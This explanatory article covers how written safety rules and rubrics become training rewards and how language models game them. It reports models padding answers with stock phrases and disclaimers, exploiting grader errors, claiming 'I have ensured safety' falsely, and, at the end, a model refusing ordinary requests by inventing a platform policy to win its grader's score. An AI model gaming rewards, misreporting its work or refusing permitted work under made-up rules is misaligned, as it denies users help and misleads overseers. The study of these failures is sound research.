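# Gaming of rule-based rewards and safety rubrics in language model training

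## What is a safety rubric, and what does it mean to game one?

A safety rubric is a list of separately checkable statements about how a language model should answer sensitive requests, such as "the refusal contains a short apology" or "the refusal does not scold the user." When developers train a model with a rubric, a grader, usually another language model, reads the model's answers and decides which statements hold. Its verdicts add up to a score, called a rule-based reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. Gaming occurs when the score rises without the behavior the developers wanted.

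Each statement on the list is a criterion. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define a rubric as a set of weighted criteria and the reward as the weighted sum of the grader's scores on them. Some rubrics apply to every prompt, others to a single one. Developers also write constitutions, which are documents of general principles like "choose the response that is less harmful". Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, object that a principle this general leaves the model giving the feedback to decide what counts as harmful. Their own rules, written at OpenAI, are much narrower and include the short apology.

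### How a score changes a model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield many answers. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic loop, in which developers have the model write several answers to each prompt in a set, score the answers, and adjust the model's parameters to make the tokens in the good answers more likely. They then repeat the process with the adjusted model.

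The score normally attaches to the whole answer. If an answer with a kind opening and a wrong fact scores well, training makes both more likely. The model being trained doesn't need to see the rules. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics but gave them only the question. Such a model can learn about the rubric only from which of its answers scored well. A good deal of the controlled evidence on gaming comes from rubrics like these, not from safety policies.

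Left alone, this process can take a model a long way from where it began. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting, and the trained model maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The KL divergence measures the drift. To estimate it, one samples answers from the trained model, works out how many times likelier each has become than it was under the starting model, and averages the logarithms. Two identical models give zero. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

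The penalty is there because the score can be trusted only within a limited range of answers. For scores that come from a learned model, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text on deep learning, explains that the penalty keeps answers near the region where that model had training data, and that without it training can collapse onto a few narrow, high-scoring answers that exploit the model's errors. Lambert reports that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback used such a penalty as of 2026. Some work on long reasoning drops it. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), a study of machine translation, removing the penalty made the outputs shorter and less informative, while a small penalty worked best and a large one held the model back.

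Lambert also derives the distribution of answers that would maximize this objective exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Real training only approximates this formula, because nobody can enumerate every possible answer. Under the formula, if one answer scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Two answers with the same score keep their original relative odds. The penalty depends only on distance from the starting model, so it is the same for an improvement as for a trick that moves the model equally far.

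The reward $r$ can come from a learned preference reward model or from a grader applying written rules. To build a preference reward model, people or other language models compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a model that scores the preferred answer higher. The fitted model can then score any answer, but it gives no reasons. The two sources can also be combined. Mu and colleagues, for example, added their rule-based reward to a learned model's score. In each case, $r$ is a proxy reward, a number that training maximizes in place of the quality the designers care about, which no one can compute.

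Developers began with human ratings and moved partly to written rules for fairly practical reasons. Lambert estimates that a single piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong language model costs less than a cent. Written rules are also easier to update. When a safety policy changes, someone has to collect new human ratings, whereas a reworded criterion applies to the next answer graded. Rules also give developers more control, because raters fill the gaps in their instructions with their own habits. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some annotators ranking answers about self-harm favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. A written criterion can exclude that, and anyone can read it afterwards to see why an answer scored as it did. However, Lambert's rule of thumb is that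 human data is noisy with little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and more bias. For gaming, bias looks like the worse fault, because noise tends to average out over thousands of answers, while a model can learn to exploit a mistake that the grader makes every time.

### Intent, wording and verdict

The designers of a safety rubric write rules whose wording captures part of what they want. A grader then reads an answer and decides whether it earns credit under each rule, and the model being trained receives only that decision.

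A rubric is incomplete when its wording leaves out part of what its writers intended, so that an answer can meet every criterion and still lack something that matters, even if the grader makes no mistakes. Grader error occurs when the grader credits a criterion that the answer does not meet. Mahmoud and colleagues make this distinction in their medical and science work, using the terms "rubric-design limitations" and "verifier failure". A more accurate grader helps only with grader error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such graders, draws that conclusion from Mahmoud and colleagues' results.

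Gaming means raising the proxy reward while the intended quality stalls or falls, whichever of the two gaps the model exploits. Many papers call it reward hacking. The definition doesn't require a plan, though both terms suggest one. If a model happens on a stock phrase that scores well and so comes to use it everywhere, it is gaming the reward, even if nothing inside the model represents the rule. A single answer cannot show gaming, because the definition concerns how the reward and the intended quality change. One has to track the reward and a separate measure of quality over the course of training. Lambert distinguishes gaming from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. A model that games a reward may score just as well on prompts it has never seen, because the problem lies in what the score measures.

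Take as an example the rule "answers about self-harm must acknowledge the user's feelings and point to help". Real rules come close to it. Mu and colleagues' rubric requires "an empathetic apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state", along with encouragement to seek help, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes much the same behavior as something the company trains into ChatGPT. Suppose someone writes that they lost their job in March and have thought about ending their life most nights since. Here is an answer of the kind the designers presumably had in mind:

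> I'm so sorry. Losing your job and then lying awake with these thoughts for months sounds exhausting, and I'm glad you said it. Do you think you might act on them tonight? If so, please call your local emergency number now, or go to someone who can stay with you. If not, a crisis line or your doctor is a good place to start. If you tell me which country you're in, I can help you find a number.

And here is one that meets the wording and not much else:

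> I understand that you are feeling sad. Help is available. Please consider contacting a mental health professional.

The stock answer names a feeling and points to help, so a careful grader has to credit it, but it would be worded the same for a teenager after a break-up and for someone in immediate danger. Both it and the attentive answer earn full marks. Under the formula above, the rule therefore raises the odds of both relative to answers that ignore the user's feelings, but leaves the odds between the two unchanged from the starting model.

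In practice, training may well push the model toward stock phrases. A grader will recognize "I understand that you are feeling sad" every time, but it will occasionally fail to credit an acknowledgement in less usual words. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an average advantage of a tenth of a point is enough to multiply the odds of the stock answer by 2.7. This is an inference from the formula, not a measured result, but it is one plausible way that a sound rule, graded nearly correctly, could produce boilerplate.

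A worse answer would also pass if it acknowledged the user's feelings, pointed to help, and then supplied the dangerous information anyway. Mu and colleagues catch this with a separate criterion for disallowed content. Each added criterion like this brings the rubric's wording closer to its intent, but closing the gap completely is harder, because a rule-based reward can score only the parts of the intent that someone has written down. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which discusses the company's public description of how its models should behave, states that models should prioritize the "letter and spirit" of higher-authority instructions when conflicts arise, and the same limit applies to scoring that spirit.

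Now an answer that fails the wording and may get credit all the same:

> I'm so sorry. Nights must be the hardest part, with so much time to think. What you feel makes sense after a loss like that, and you don't have to carry it alone.

This answer never points to help, though many readers would like it better than the stock one. "You don't have to carry it alone" hints that help exists, and a generous grader will count the hint as the missing half of the criterion. That involves two mistakes, both of which Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical and science grading: crediting a two-part criterion when only one part is present, and crediting a claim that the answer leaves unstated. Shan and Shao mention a cruder variety, in which the model repeats the rubric's wording and writes something like "I have ensured safety" without having done so.

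Mu and colleagues checked their graders against answers they had labeled by hand. The largest grader was right 98% of the time on whether an answer acknowledged the user's emotional state, and 88% of the time on whether it gently encouraged the user to seek help. It was therefore less reliable on the second half of the example rule, where it got about one verdict in eight wrong. Those figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers had tuned the grader's instructions on the same collection of answers. They are also weak evidence of how accurately the grader would judge answers from a model that had trained against it for weeks. And they don't separate credit wrongly given, which rewards bad answers, from credit wrongly withheld, which steers training away from good ones.

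Small choices of wording can make a rubric miss its intent, so that it rejects good answers as well as accepting poor ones. Mu and colleagues print three answers to a user who asks for a way to end their life. One expressed sympathy and told the user to reach out to someone, which would probably satisfy "point to help", but they marked it down because it did not encourage professional help. Another lost marks for giving a US hotline. The answer they labeled ideal offered sympathy, suggested a mental health professional, and closed with "Unfortunately, I cannot help with that request." Withholding a method is plainly right, but it is less clear that a person in that state should read this line last. Their rubric does not mark it down and lists a statement of inability to comply as desirable here. It also lists requests for more information as undesired in self-harm answers, so the attentive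 answer above would lose credit for asking about tonight and about the user's country.

### When a disclaimer is gaming

Stock disclaimers alone are weak evidence of gaming, though they are the symptom people usually point to. Mu and colleagues' rubric for self-harm conversations lists a disclaimer as desired, such as a note that the model is not a trained professional. A model that adds one is doing what its designers asked, even if it sounds stiff. The same is true of formulaic refusals. Their trained model gave the same one-sentence apology and refusal to a request for malicious code and to a question about how to build a bomb. The researchers, who wanted refusals of that kind to be short and plain, labeled both ideal.

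A disclaimer becomes gaming when it still earns credit but no longer serves its purpose. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy the safety criteria in their medical and science rubrics by appending boilerplate disclaimers. For example, a rubric for questions about painkillers might give credit for advising the user to consult a doctor. An answer that gives the wrong dose but ends with that advice would still earn the credit. If training leads the model to add the advice to every answer but not to give correct doses more often, the reward rises without the answers improving.

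The sentence about the doctor may be identical in an answer that follows the policy and one that games the rubric. To tell them apart, we need the written policy, which shows whether the designers wanted a disclaimer there, and a measure of quality independent of the rubric. Lambert lists hedging, over-apologizing and over-refusal (refusing requests that the written policy says to answer) among the common signs of over-optimization in early chat models, but he says it is still an open research question which training errors cause them. He mostly discusses learned preference reward models, so a model can hedge and apologize too much without having been trained on written rules.

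## How are written safety rules turned into a reward?

Developers have used several methods to turn written safety rules into training rewards since at least 2022. The methods differ in who or what checks an answer against the rules, and in how much of the result the reward reflects.

### Early designs, 2022 to 2023

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had 23 rules, including "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice" (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). The researchers kept each rule short enough for a rater to understand without reading the others. They showed a rater one rule, asked the rater to try to get the model to break it, and then asked whether the model had broken it. They used these judgements to train a rule reward model, which takes a dialogue and the text of one rule and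 estimates the probability that the chatbot broke that rule.

Sparrow's training reward added the average of the rule scores to the score of a learned preference reward model, after rescaling both to comparable ranges. It also included simple programmed checks for valid and concise answers. With many rules, a low score on one barely lowers the average, so an answer that scores 0.01 on one rule and 1 on the other 22 still averages 0.96. To pick the best of several finished answers, Glaese and colleagues used a geometric mean, which would give 0.82 for the same scores.

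People who set out to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. When the researchers trained on the preference score alone, raters liked the answers more but the chatbot broke more rules. The full training brought no improvement on five of the rules, including those on stereotypes, insults and medical advice. The researchers suspect this was partly because they had collected less data on these rules, out of concern for the raters' well-being. By Mu and colleagues' count, building Sparrow took more than 14,000 annotated conversations.

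Three months later, Anthropic replaced human judgments of harm with a model's. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) first had a model criticize and rewrite its own harmful answers, each time under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each of a large set of hostile prompts. A feedback model chose between the two answers using one principle, such as picking what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

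The researchers trained a preference model to reproduce the probabilities that the feedback model gave to A and to B. The training data combined 182,831 of these comparisons about harm with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and the preference model's score served as the reward. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it became nearly certain of every choice, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped, but overtrained models still slipped into harsh replies and stock reassurance.

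The final stage of Constitutional AI trains the model on a single score from a preference model. The written principles affect that score only indirectly, through the labels used to train the preference model. OpenAI used a more direct method for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a "rule-based reward model", which is GPT-4 given instructions but no worked examples. It reads an answer and a multiple-choice rubric written by a person. In a simplified version, the options are a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style, disallowed content, and a safe answer that isn't a refusal. The developers rewarded refusals on prompts they knew to be harmful and answers on prompts they knew to be safe.

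The fuller rubric that OpenAI printed has options from A to R. The first permits only an apology beginning with "I" and a statement of inability. The refusal must not contain the word "we", give a reason, or mention safety, laws or policies. Much of the flatness of refusals from that period was therefore required by the rubric. OpenAI added the classifier's verdict to the score of a learned preference reward model, and chose the weights so that the verdict would override the learned model's unwanted preferences. GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but this figure reflects all of OpenAI's safety training combined.

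### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues turned this idea into a general method, published in November 2024. It starts from two written policies. A content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behavior policy assigns each category one of three response types. A request for malware calls for a hard refusal, meaning a brief apology and a statement of inability. A message from someone who says they want to end their life calls for a soft refusal, which is more sympathetic and directs the person to help. The third type is "comply", so the model should write a story whose main character commits suicide if a user requests one.

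The response type determines which rules apply, so if a safe question is marked for refusal, a curt apology earns full marks even when the grader reads it accurately. Mu and colleagues assigned response types automatically and compared the results with human labels. The human labels agreed for 90% of the prompts that the automatic system had marked for a hard refusal, 96% of those marked for a soft refusal, and 85% of those marked "comply".

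The rules are built from 21 yes/no criteria, which Mu and colleagues call propositions. The same criterion can count for or against an answer, depending on the response type. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but undesired in a hard refusal. The researchers split their policies into these criteria because they had found that language models were more accurate on narrow questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, than on rating an answer against a long policy.

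For each criterion, the grader receives the conversation, a description of the criterion and a few examples, and outputs yes or no. Mu and colleagues used a grader trained only to be helpful, because it was more precise at detecting disallowed content. They scored each criterion by the probability the grader gave to "yes", so if it gave a 60% probability that an answer contained an apology, the answer got 0.6 for that criterion. An answer that already contains an apology can therefore still gain reward by making the apology easier for the grader to recognize.

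These probabilities are the first kind of number, or feature, in the reward. The other kind describes the answer as a whole. Mu and colleagues defined five classes: ideal, acceptable with flaws of style, unacceptable, illogical, and disallowed. They estimated the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant criteria, then scaled the five results to sum to one. A prompt that calls for a hard refusal has 20 features in all, 15 for criteria and five for classes. The total reward for answer $c$ to prompt $p$ is

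$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score of a learned preference reward model, $\phi_i$ is the value of feature $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. In the main experiments people had trained $R_{\text{rm}}$ on helpfulness alone, with no unsafe requests in the data. The sum on the right is the rule-based reward.

To find the weights, Mu and colleagues needed answers in a known order of quality. They had a model write four answers to each training prompt. If the prompt called for a refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults such as a judgmental tone, and one answer containing the disallowed material. The written policy fixes the order, so no person had to rank anything. The researchers then chose the weights that minimize a hinge loss:

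$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_a,\,c_b)\in D} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the set of comparisons, and $c_a$ is the better answer in each. A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better answer scores at least one point higher. Because there are so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per response type seem to be enough.

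When asked how to make a bomb, the model that Mu and colleagues trained with their method replied, "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request." A model trained only for helpfulness also refused, but at length and with remarks about what it did and did not want to do, and the researchers labeled its answer a bad, judgmental refusal. A third possible answer gives the instructions. The table shows scores for all three answers. The learned model's scores are invented for illustration, and the class weights are a hand-set alternative that the researchers tried alongside the fitted ones. For simplicity, the example assumes that the grader is certain of each class and that the separate criteria carry no weight.

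| Answer | Learned model's score | Class | Rule-based reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb-making instructions | 1.5 | Disallowed | −1 | 0.5 |
| Long, judgmental refusal | 1.0 | Unacceptable | −1/3 | 0.67 |
| Short apology and refusal | 0.5 | Ideal | 1 | 1.5 |

The learned model's score alone would rank the instructions first. (The real helpfulness model did not separate the three kinds of answer.) Adding the rule-based reward reverses the order, but the hinge loss is still above zero. The short refusal scores only 0.83 above the judgmental one, which adds 0.17 to the loss, and the judgmental refusal scores only 0.17 above the instructions, which adds 0.83. Fitting would therefore increase the weights. At 2.25 times their size, the totals are −0.75 for the instructions, 0.25 for the judgmental refusal and 2.75 for the short refusal. Each gap is then at least one point, so the loss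 is zero.

The loss uses the same one-point margin for every comparison. A judgmental refusal must score one point higher than bomb-making instructions, and a polite refusal must score one point higher than a judgmental one, although the first difference matters far more. The fitted weights put answers in the right order but don't measure how much worse one answer is than another.

### Results, and the effect of the grader

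In their main comparison, Mu and colleagues trained three large models, comparable in size to GPT-4. One had only helpfulness data, one also had safety data from human annotators, and one had the rule-based reward. Members of the research team then judged the models' answers to 283 requests that a model should answer and 70 that it should refuse, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The model with the rule-based reward answered 97.0% of the safe requests, compared with 84.7% for the model with human safety data. But it was somewhat less safe, with 97.3% of its answers free of disallowed content, compared with 100% for the model with human safety data. The researchers' main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which was 97.1 for the rule-based reward, 91.7 for human safety data and 95.8 for helpfulness data alone.

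F1 gives equal weight to avoiding harm and avoiding over-refusal, and the result depends on that choice. On 790 unsafe prompts from public chat logs, two separate moderation tools flagged disallowed content in about 4% or 5% of responses from the model with the rule-based reward, compared with about 1% from the model with human safety data. A developer mainly worried about rare, serious harm could reasonably prefer the human data. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the researchers first fine-tuned the rule-trained model on the ideal answers from their synthetic set. A version without that step refused more safe requests.

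Mu and colleagues also ran a larger automatic evaluation, which favored their method by 94.4 to 91.1. It used new prompts but the same criteria and grader that had supplied the training reward, so it would probably have missed any grader mistake that a trained model had learned to exploit. They acknowledge that the errors could be correlated, which is one reason they added the human evaluation. They report human scores for unsafe content and over-refusal, but only automatic scores for refusal style, where stock phrasing would show up first.

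Grader quality matters a great deal. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on the 518 answers they had labeled by hand. Averaged over the criteria, the smallest grader was right 43.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing on yes/no questions. The next two reached 68.1% and 74.8%, and the largest reached 93.6%. They then trained a medium-sized model against each grader in turn. Safety stayed roughly constant, and over-refusal declined as the grader grew. Refusal style was good with the smallest grader, worse with the middle ones, and good again with the largest.

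Their explanation is that a weak grader rewards refusing almost regardless of the request, so the trained model becomes practiced at refusing. A somewhat better grader teaches it to refuse less often but can't yet judge style. Grader errors on individual criteria may also account for part of the dip. An ideal hard refusal must contain nothing beyond the refusal itself. The smallest grader correctly judged whether an answer contained extra material 92% of the time, the two middle graders 8% and 10%, and the largest 89%. The medium grader also recognized a plain statement of inability only 29% of the time, compared with 94% for the next smaller grader. A model trained against the middle graders was therefore getting wrong signals about what a good refusal looks like. Higher average accuracy did not guarantee better behavior on every criterion.

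### Whole specifications and rubrics for single prompts

Mu and colleagues broke their policies into small questions because they did not trust a grader with the whole text. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, described by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues in December 2024, does give the grader the text. The developers first fine-tune a model on examples of reasoning that refer to the company's safety specifications, so that it can recall and apply them without seeing them in the prompt. During reinforcement learning, a grader with access to the relevant specification then scores the model's answers to safety-related prompts. The grader doesn't see the reasoning behind an answer, so training doesn't directly reward reasoning that merely looks compliant.

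A grader that reads the full specification can penalize a fault that no separate criterion covers, so an incomplete rubric matters less. But it may also make more errors, if Mu and colleagues are right that models judge narrow questions more accurately. They reported this as an observation about the models they had in 2024, and the difference may well be smaller for stronger graders. Shan and Shao group deliberative alignment with Constitutional AI because both apply a fixed set of principles to every prompt.

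Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 goes the other way and writes a new rubric for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this for medical and science questions. For each of about 40,000 prompts, a language model read a reference answer and wrote between 7 and 20 criteria, marking each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Every criterion had to make sense in isolation, so that a grader could check it without specialist knowledge. The reward is a normalized weighted score:

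$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps every score between 0 and 1, so that a prompt with 20 criteria doesn't count for more than one with seven. The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They worded pitfalls positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so an answer earns credit by staying clear of them.

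A made-up rubric for a question about painkillers could make it essential to state the correct maximum dose, important to mention liver disease, and optional to use plain language. Its pitfall is advising the user to combine two products that contain the same drug. The weights add up to 2.9. An answer that gets only the dose wrong scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. An answer that says only "I can't advise on that" earns 0.9/2.9, or 0.31, for avoiding the pitfall, even if the grader gives it nothing for plain language. How much this credit matters depends on the other answers. Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO, a training algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. They used groups of 16, so credit that all 16 answers receive cancels out.

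They also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which lets the grader decide how much each criterion counts. This gave the best results overall. In one experiment, they trained models on prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 other prompts from the set. A model trained on ratings given without a rubric scored 23.9%. The score rose to 31.7% when the grader compared each answer with a reference answer, and to 35.9% when it used a machine-written rubric based on the reference. Physicians' rubrics did about as well, at 34.8%, while machine-written rubrics produced without a reference answer reached 32.0%. In separate experiments, using the same general criteria for every prompt, such as "response is concise", did worse than using rubrics written for each prompt.

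HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, so these gains could partly reflect practice at satisfying rubrics. The researchers found smaller gains on multiple-choice science questions, which are scored without rubrics. This is some evidence of real improvement, though more in knowledge and reasoning than in safety.

The format has since spread widely. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites rubric work on legal tasks, financial analysis and slide design. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) uses rubrics as a reward for factual accuracy in long answers. Each rubric lists key points, marks whether each is required, and quotes supporting evidence where a reference is available. Two language models draft the points for each question because, in a pilot on 75 questions, the two together covered what a varied set of other models would write. Broad coverage matters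 because an answer gets no credit for a correct point that isn't on the list.

### A rubric drawn from a constitution

A constitution covers far more kinds of behavior than 21 criteria can, but in much vaguer terms. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tried to combine the breadth of a constitution with the precision of specific criteria. They had Claude Opus 4.7 go through Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and write a graded item for each behavior that the document encourages or discourages. Each of the 329 items has a definition, a scoring scale, a quotation from the constitution and notes for the grader. About 60% of them concern avoiding harm or being helpful.

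The researchers revised the items until each described a single behavior and a higher score always meant more of it. For example, they split a scale that ran from harsh to soft feedback into two items. Some behaviors can't be judged from one answer. If a user says they love a poem and the model praises it, the praise may be deserved, or the model may be flattering the user, which is called sycophancy. For these items, the grader gets a second answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed and checks whether the model's assessment changes.

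For their experiments Gaebler and colleagues kept 89 items, mostly those on which answers differed often enough to be informative. They worked with three open models: Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model graded a set of candidate answers on the 89 items. It then read the full constitution and ranked the same candidates by repeatedly picking the best one left. The reward is again a weighted sum,

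$$r_\beta(x,y) = \beta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$$

where $\phi$ lists the 89 scores and $\beta$ the weights (a different quantity from the $\beta$ that sets the price of drifting). The researchers chose the weights that made the observed rankings most likely, on the assumption that the chance of picking an answer is proportional to $e^{r}$.

This resembles the fitting step in Rule Based Rewards, except that Mu and colleagues derived their rankings from written policy, so the weights only had to enforce an order that people had already decided on. Gaebler and colleagues took their rankings from a model's reading of a constitution, so any quirk in that reading passes into the weights. For example, the constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight fitted to Gemma's rankings rewarded it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative, as it should be, for GPT-OSS. This fault would have been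 hard to see in a reward model with a single output, but here the researchers could see that one weight had the wrong sign and change it. After they replaced it with a penalty on sycophancy, the trained models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user had claimed to like it, including for kinds of text absent from training.

Other adjustments had mixed results. Giving helpfulness more weight made the models' answers to harmful requests more useful but also more harmful. Some trade-off was to be expected, because the researchers had selected prompts where the more helpful of two answers was the less safe one.

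These experiments optimize against the reward far less than reinforcement learning does. Gaebler and colleagues scored a fixed pool of candidate answers for each prompt and fine-tuned the model to imitate the highest-scoring one. For a harmful request, the pool held at most four answers, one of them an outright refusal. A model trained this way can't discover new ways to game the reward by trial and error, because the reward never scores anything the model writes during training. The researchers say they have not tested whether stronger optimization would lead to reward hacking.

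### Distilled rules and directly scored rules

Some of these designs apply the rules only before reinforcement learning begins. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with a pool of 100 safety rules. For each pair of answers, they selected five, favoring rules that were relevant to the prompt and on which the two answers differed most. A language model rated both answers from 0 to 1 under each of the five rules, and the answer with the higher average became the preferred one. The researchers then trained a reward model on these preferences and used its score to train two small Llama models.

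The reward model learns only which answer won. A pair with averages of 0.81 and 0.80 produces the same label as a pair with 0.95 and 0.10, and neither label records which rules decided the result. This process is called distillation because the developers apply the rules to a set of examples, and a model then learns from the examples what to reward. Constitutional AI distills its principles in the same way, but its labels partly preserve the feedback model's confidence. Distillation can work well on comparisons like those in the training data. In January 2025, Li and colleagues' reward model had the highest safety score on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. But RewardBench uses fixed pairs of answers, so it doesn't test a reward model on the new answers that a language model produces during training.

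In the GPT-4 classifier, Rule Based Rewards, deliberative alignment and *Rubrics as Rewards*, a grader takes the written rules and each new answer as input and scores the answer directly. Sparrow's rule reward model was trained on human labels, but it also takes the text of a rule as input and returns a separate score for each rule.

A distilled reward may favor some feature of the training examples that no rule mentions, and correcting it usually means relabeling data and training the reward model again. In Mu and colleagues' human safety data, for example, an imbalance in the rankings produced a reward model that led the chatbot to refuse every safe request in their evaluation. Directly scored rules are quicker to fix because a reworded criterion takes effect at once, but the grader is itself a learned model that can misjudge unfamiliar answers.

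The total reward in Rule Based Rewards, $R_{\text{tot}}$, contains one learned term and one directly scored term. If $R_{\text{tot}}$ goes up during training while the answers get worse, either term could be the cause, and the total alone won't show which.

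## What do models learn when they satisfy only the wording of a safety rule?

In their 2022 work on Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues gave an early report of models learning stock phrases from written safety principles. They found that a model trained for too long could become overly harsh in answering harmful prompts, or could add comforting boilerplate, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to its answers to most hostile prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model reasonably began by saying that the idea was false and deeply harmful. It then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more, although nothing in the question called for comfort.

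The researchers call this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. They do not trace the phrases to a particular principle. However, one principle favored the answer a polite and friendly person would give, so a kind closing line could decide a close comparison on any topic. Condemning the user might do the same under a principle about harm. Either habit would then be rewarded on nearly every hostile prompt.

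Bai and colleagues tried several countermeasures, including rewording principles to steer the feedback model away from accusatory or over-reactive answers. They also drew a principle at random for each comparison, which made the preference model's scores more robust than using the same principle throughout. A phrase favored under one principle brings less advantage if the next comparison uses another.

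The remaining change was to soften the labels. When the feedback model chose without reasoning first, its own probabilities worked much better as training targets than a flat 0 or 1. When it reasoned first and became nearly certain, a limit of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and the final limit of 40% to 60% helped more. The arithmetic of preference models suggests why. A standard preference model fits a label of probability $p$ by giving the two answers a score gap of

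$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is about 4.6 when $p$ is 99% and only 0.4 when $p$ is 60%. With the tighter limit, no single comparison can teach the preference model that one answer is vastly better than another, so a trained model has less to gain from exaggerating whatever made the difference.

Bai and colleagues judged these improvements by reading answers. They do not report how often the comforting phrases appeared before or after the changes, so the size of the problem and how much each remedy helped are unknown. The reward came from a preference model distilled from the principles, so the phrases could reflect the principles, the feedback model's choices, or the way the preference model generalized from those choices.

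### Refusals that cite invented rules

There is much better evidence that training caused a stranger behavior, although the rules in that experiment were about following instructions in general and mentioned harmlessness only in passing. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders that reason before scoring produce better models than graders that score immediately. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the authority on what counts as a good answer, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores on about 164,000 examples. Some of these graders learned only to output a score, while others also learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning.

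The smaller graders supplied the reward for training three chat models for up to 1,200 steps. During training, gpt-oss-120b scored each model's answers to 1,000 test prompts as a check on whether the rising reward reflected better answers.

Each grader worked from a list of five rules. One rule marked out which text was the answer. The others told the grader to put faithful execution of the user's instruction ahead of helpfulness, accuracy, detail and harmlessness, to mark down answers containing more or less than the user asked for, to be objective, and to treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor. The grader gave one overall score from 0 to 9 under the whole list, and no verdict on the separate rules. In this respect it was closer to the 1-to-10 rating in *Rubrics as Rewards* than to the yes/no criteria in Rule Based Rewards. The reward was the expected score,

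$$s = \sum_{x=0}^{9} x\,p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability the grader gives to score $x$. A grader that puts 70% on a 9 and 30% on an 8 gives a reward of 8.7, so, as in Rule Based Rewards, making the grader more certain still pays.

Graders that didn't reason led to the usual gaming. Most of the chat models eventually earned the maximum score from the grader used in training, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then collapsed. Larger graders delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent the collapse at any of the four strengths that Liu and colleagues tried with their largest grader.

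When chat models were trained with reasoning graders, their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rapidly, and stayed high. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the model trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, had learned to refuse ordinary requests. When one user asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful, the model declined, saying that platform policy forbade writing essays. It then made up a policy that prohibited exactly what the user had asked for and repeatedly declared its own refusal correct, presenting all this as if it came from outside the answer. The researchers inspected about 100 outputs by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

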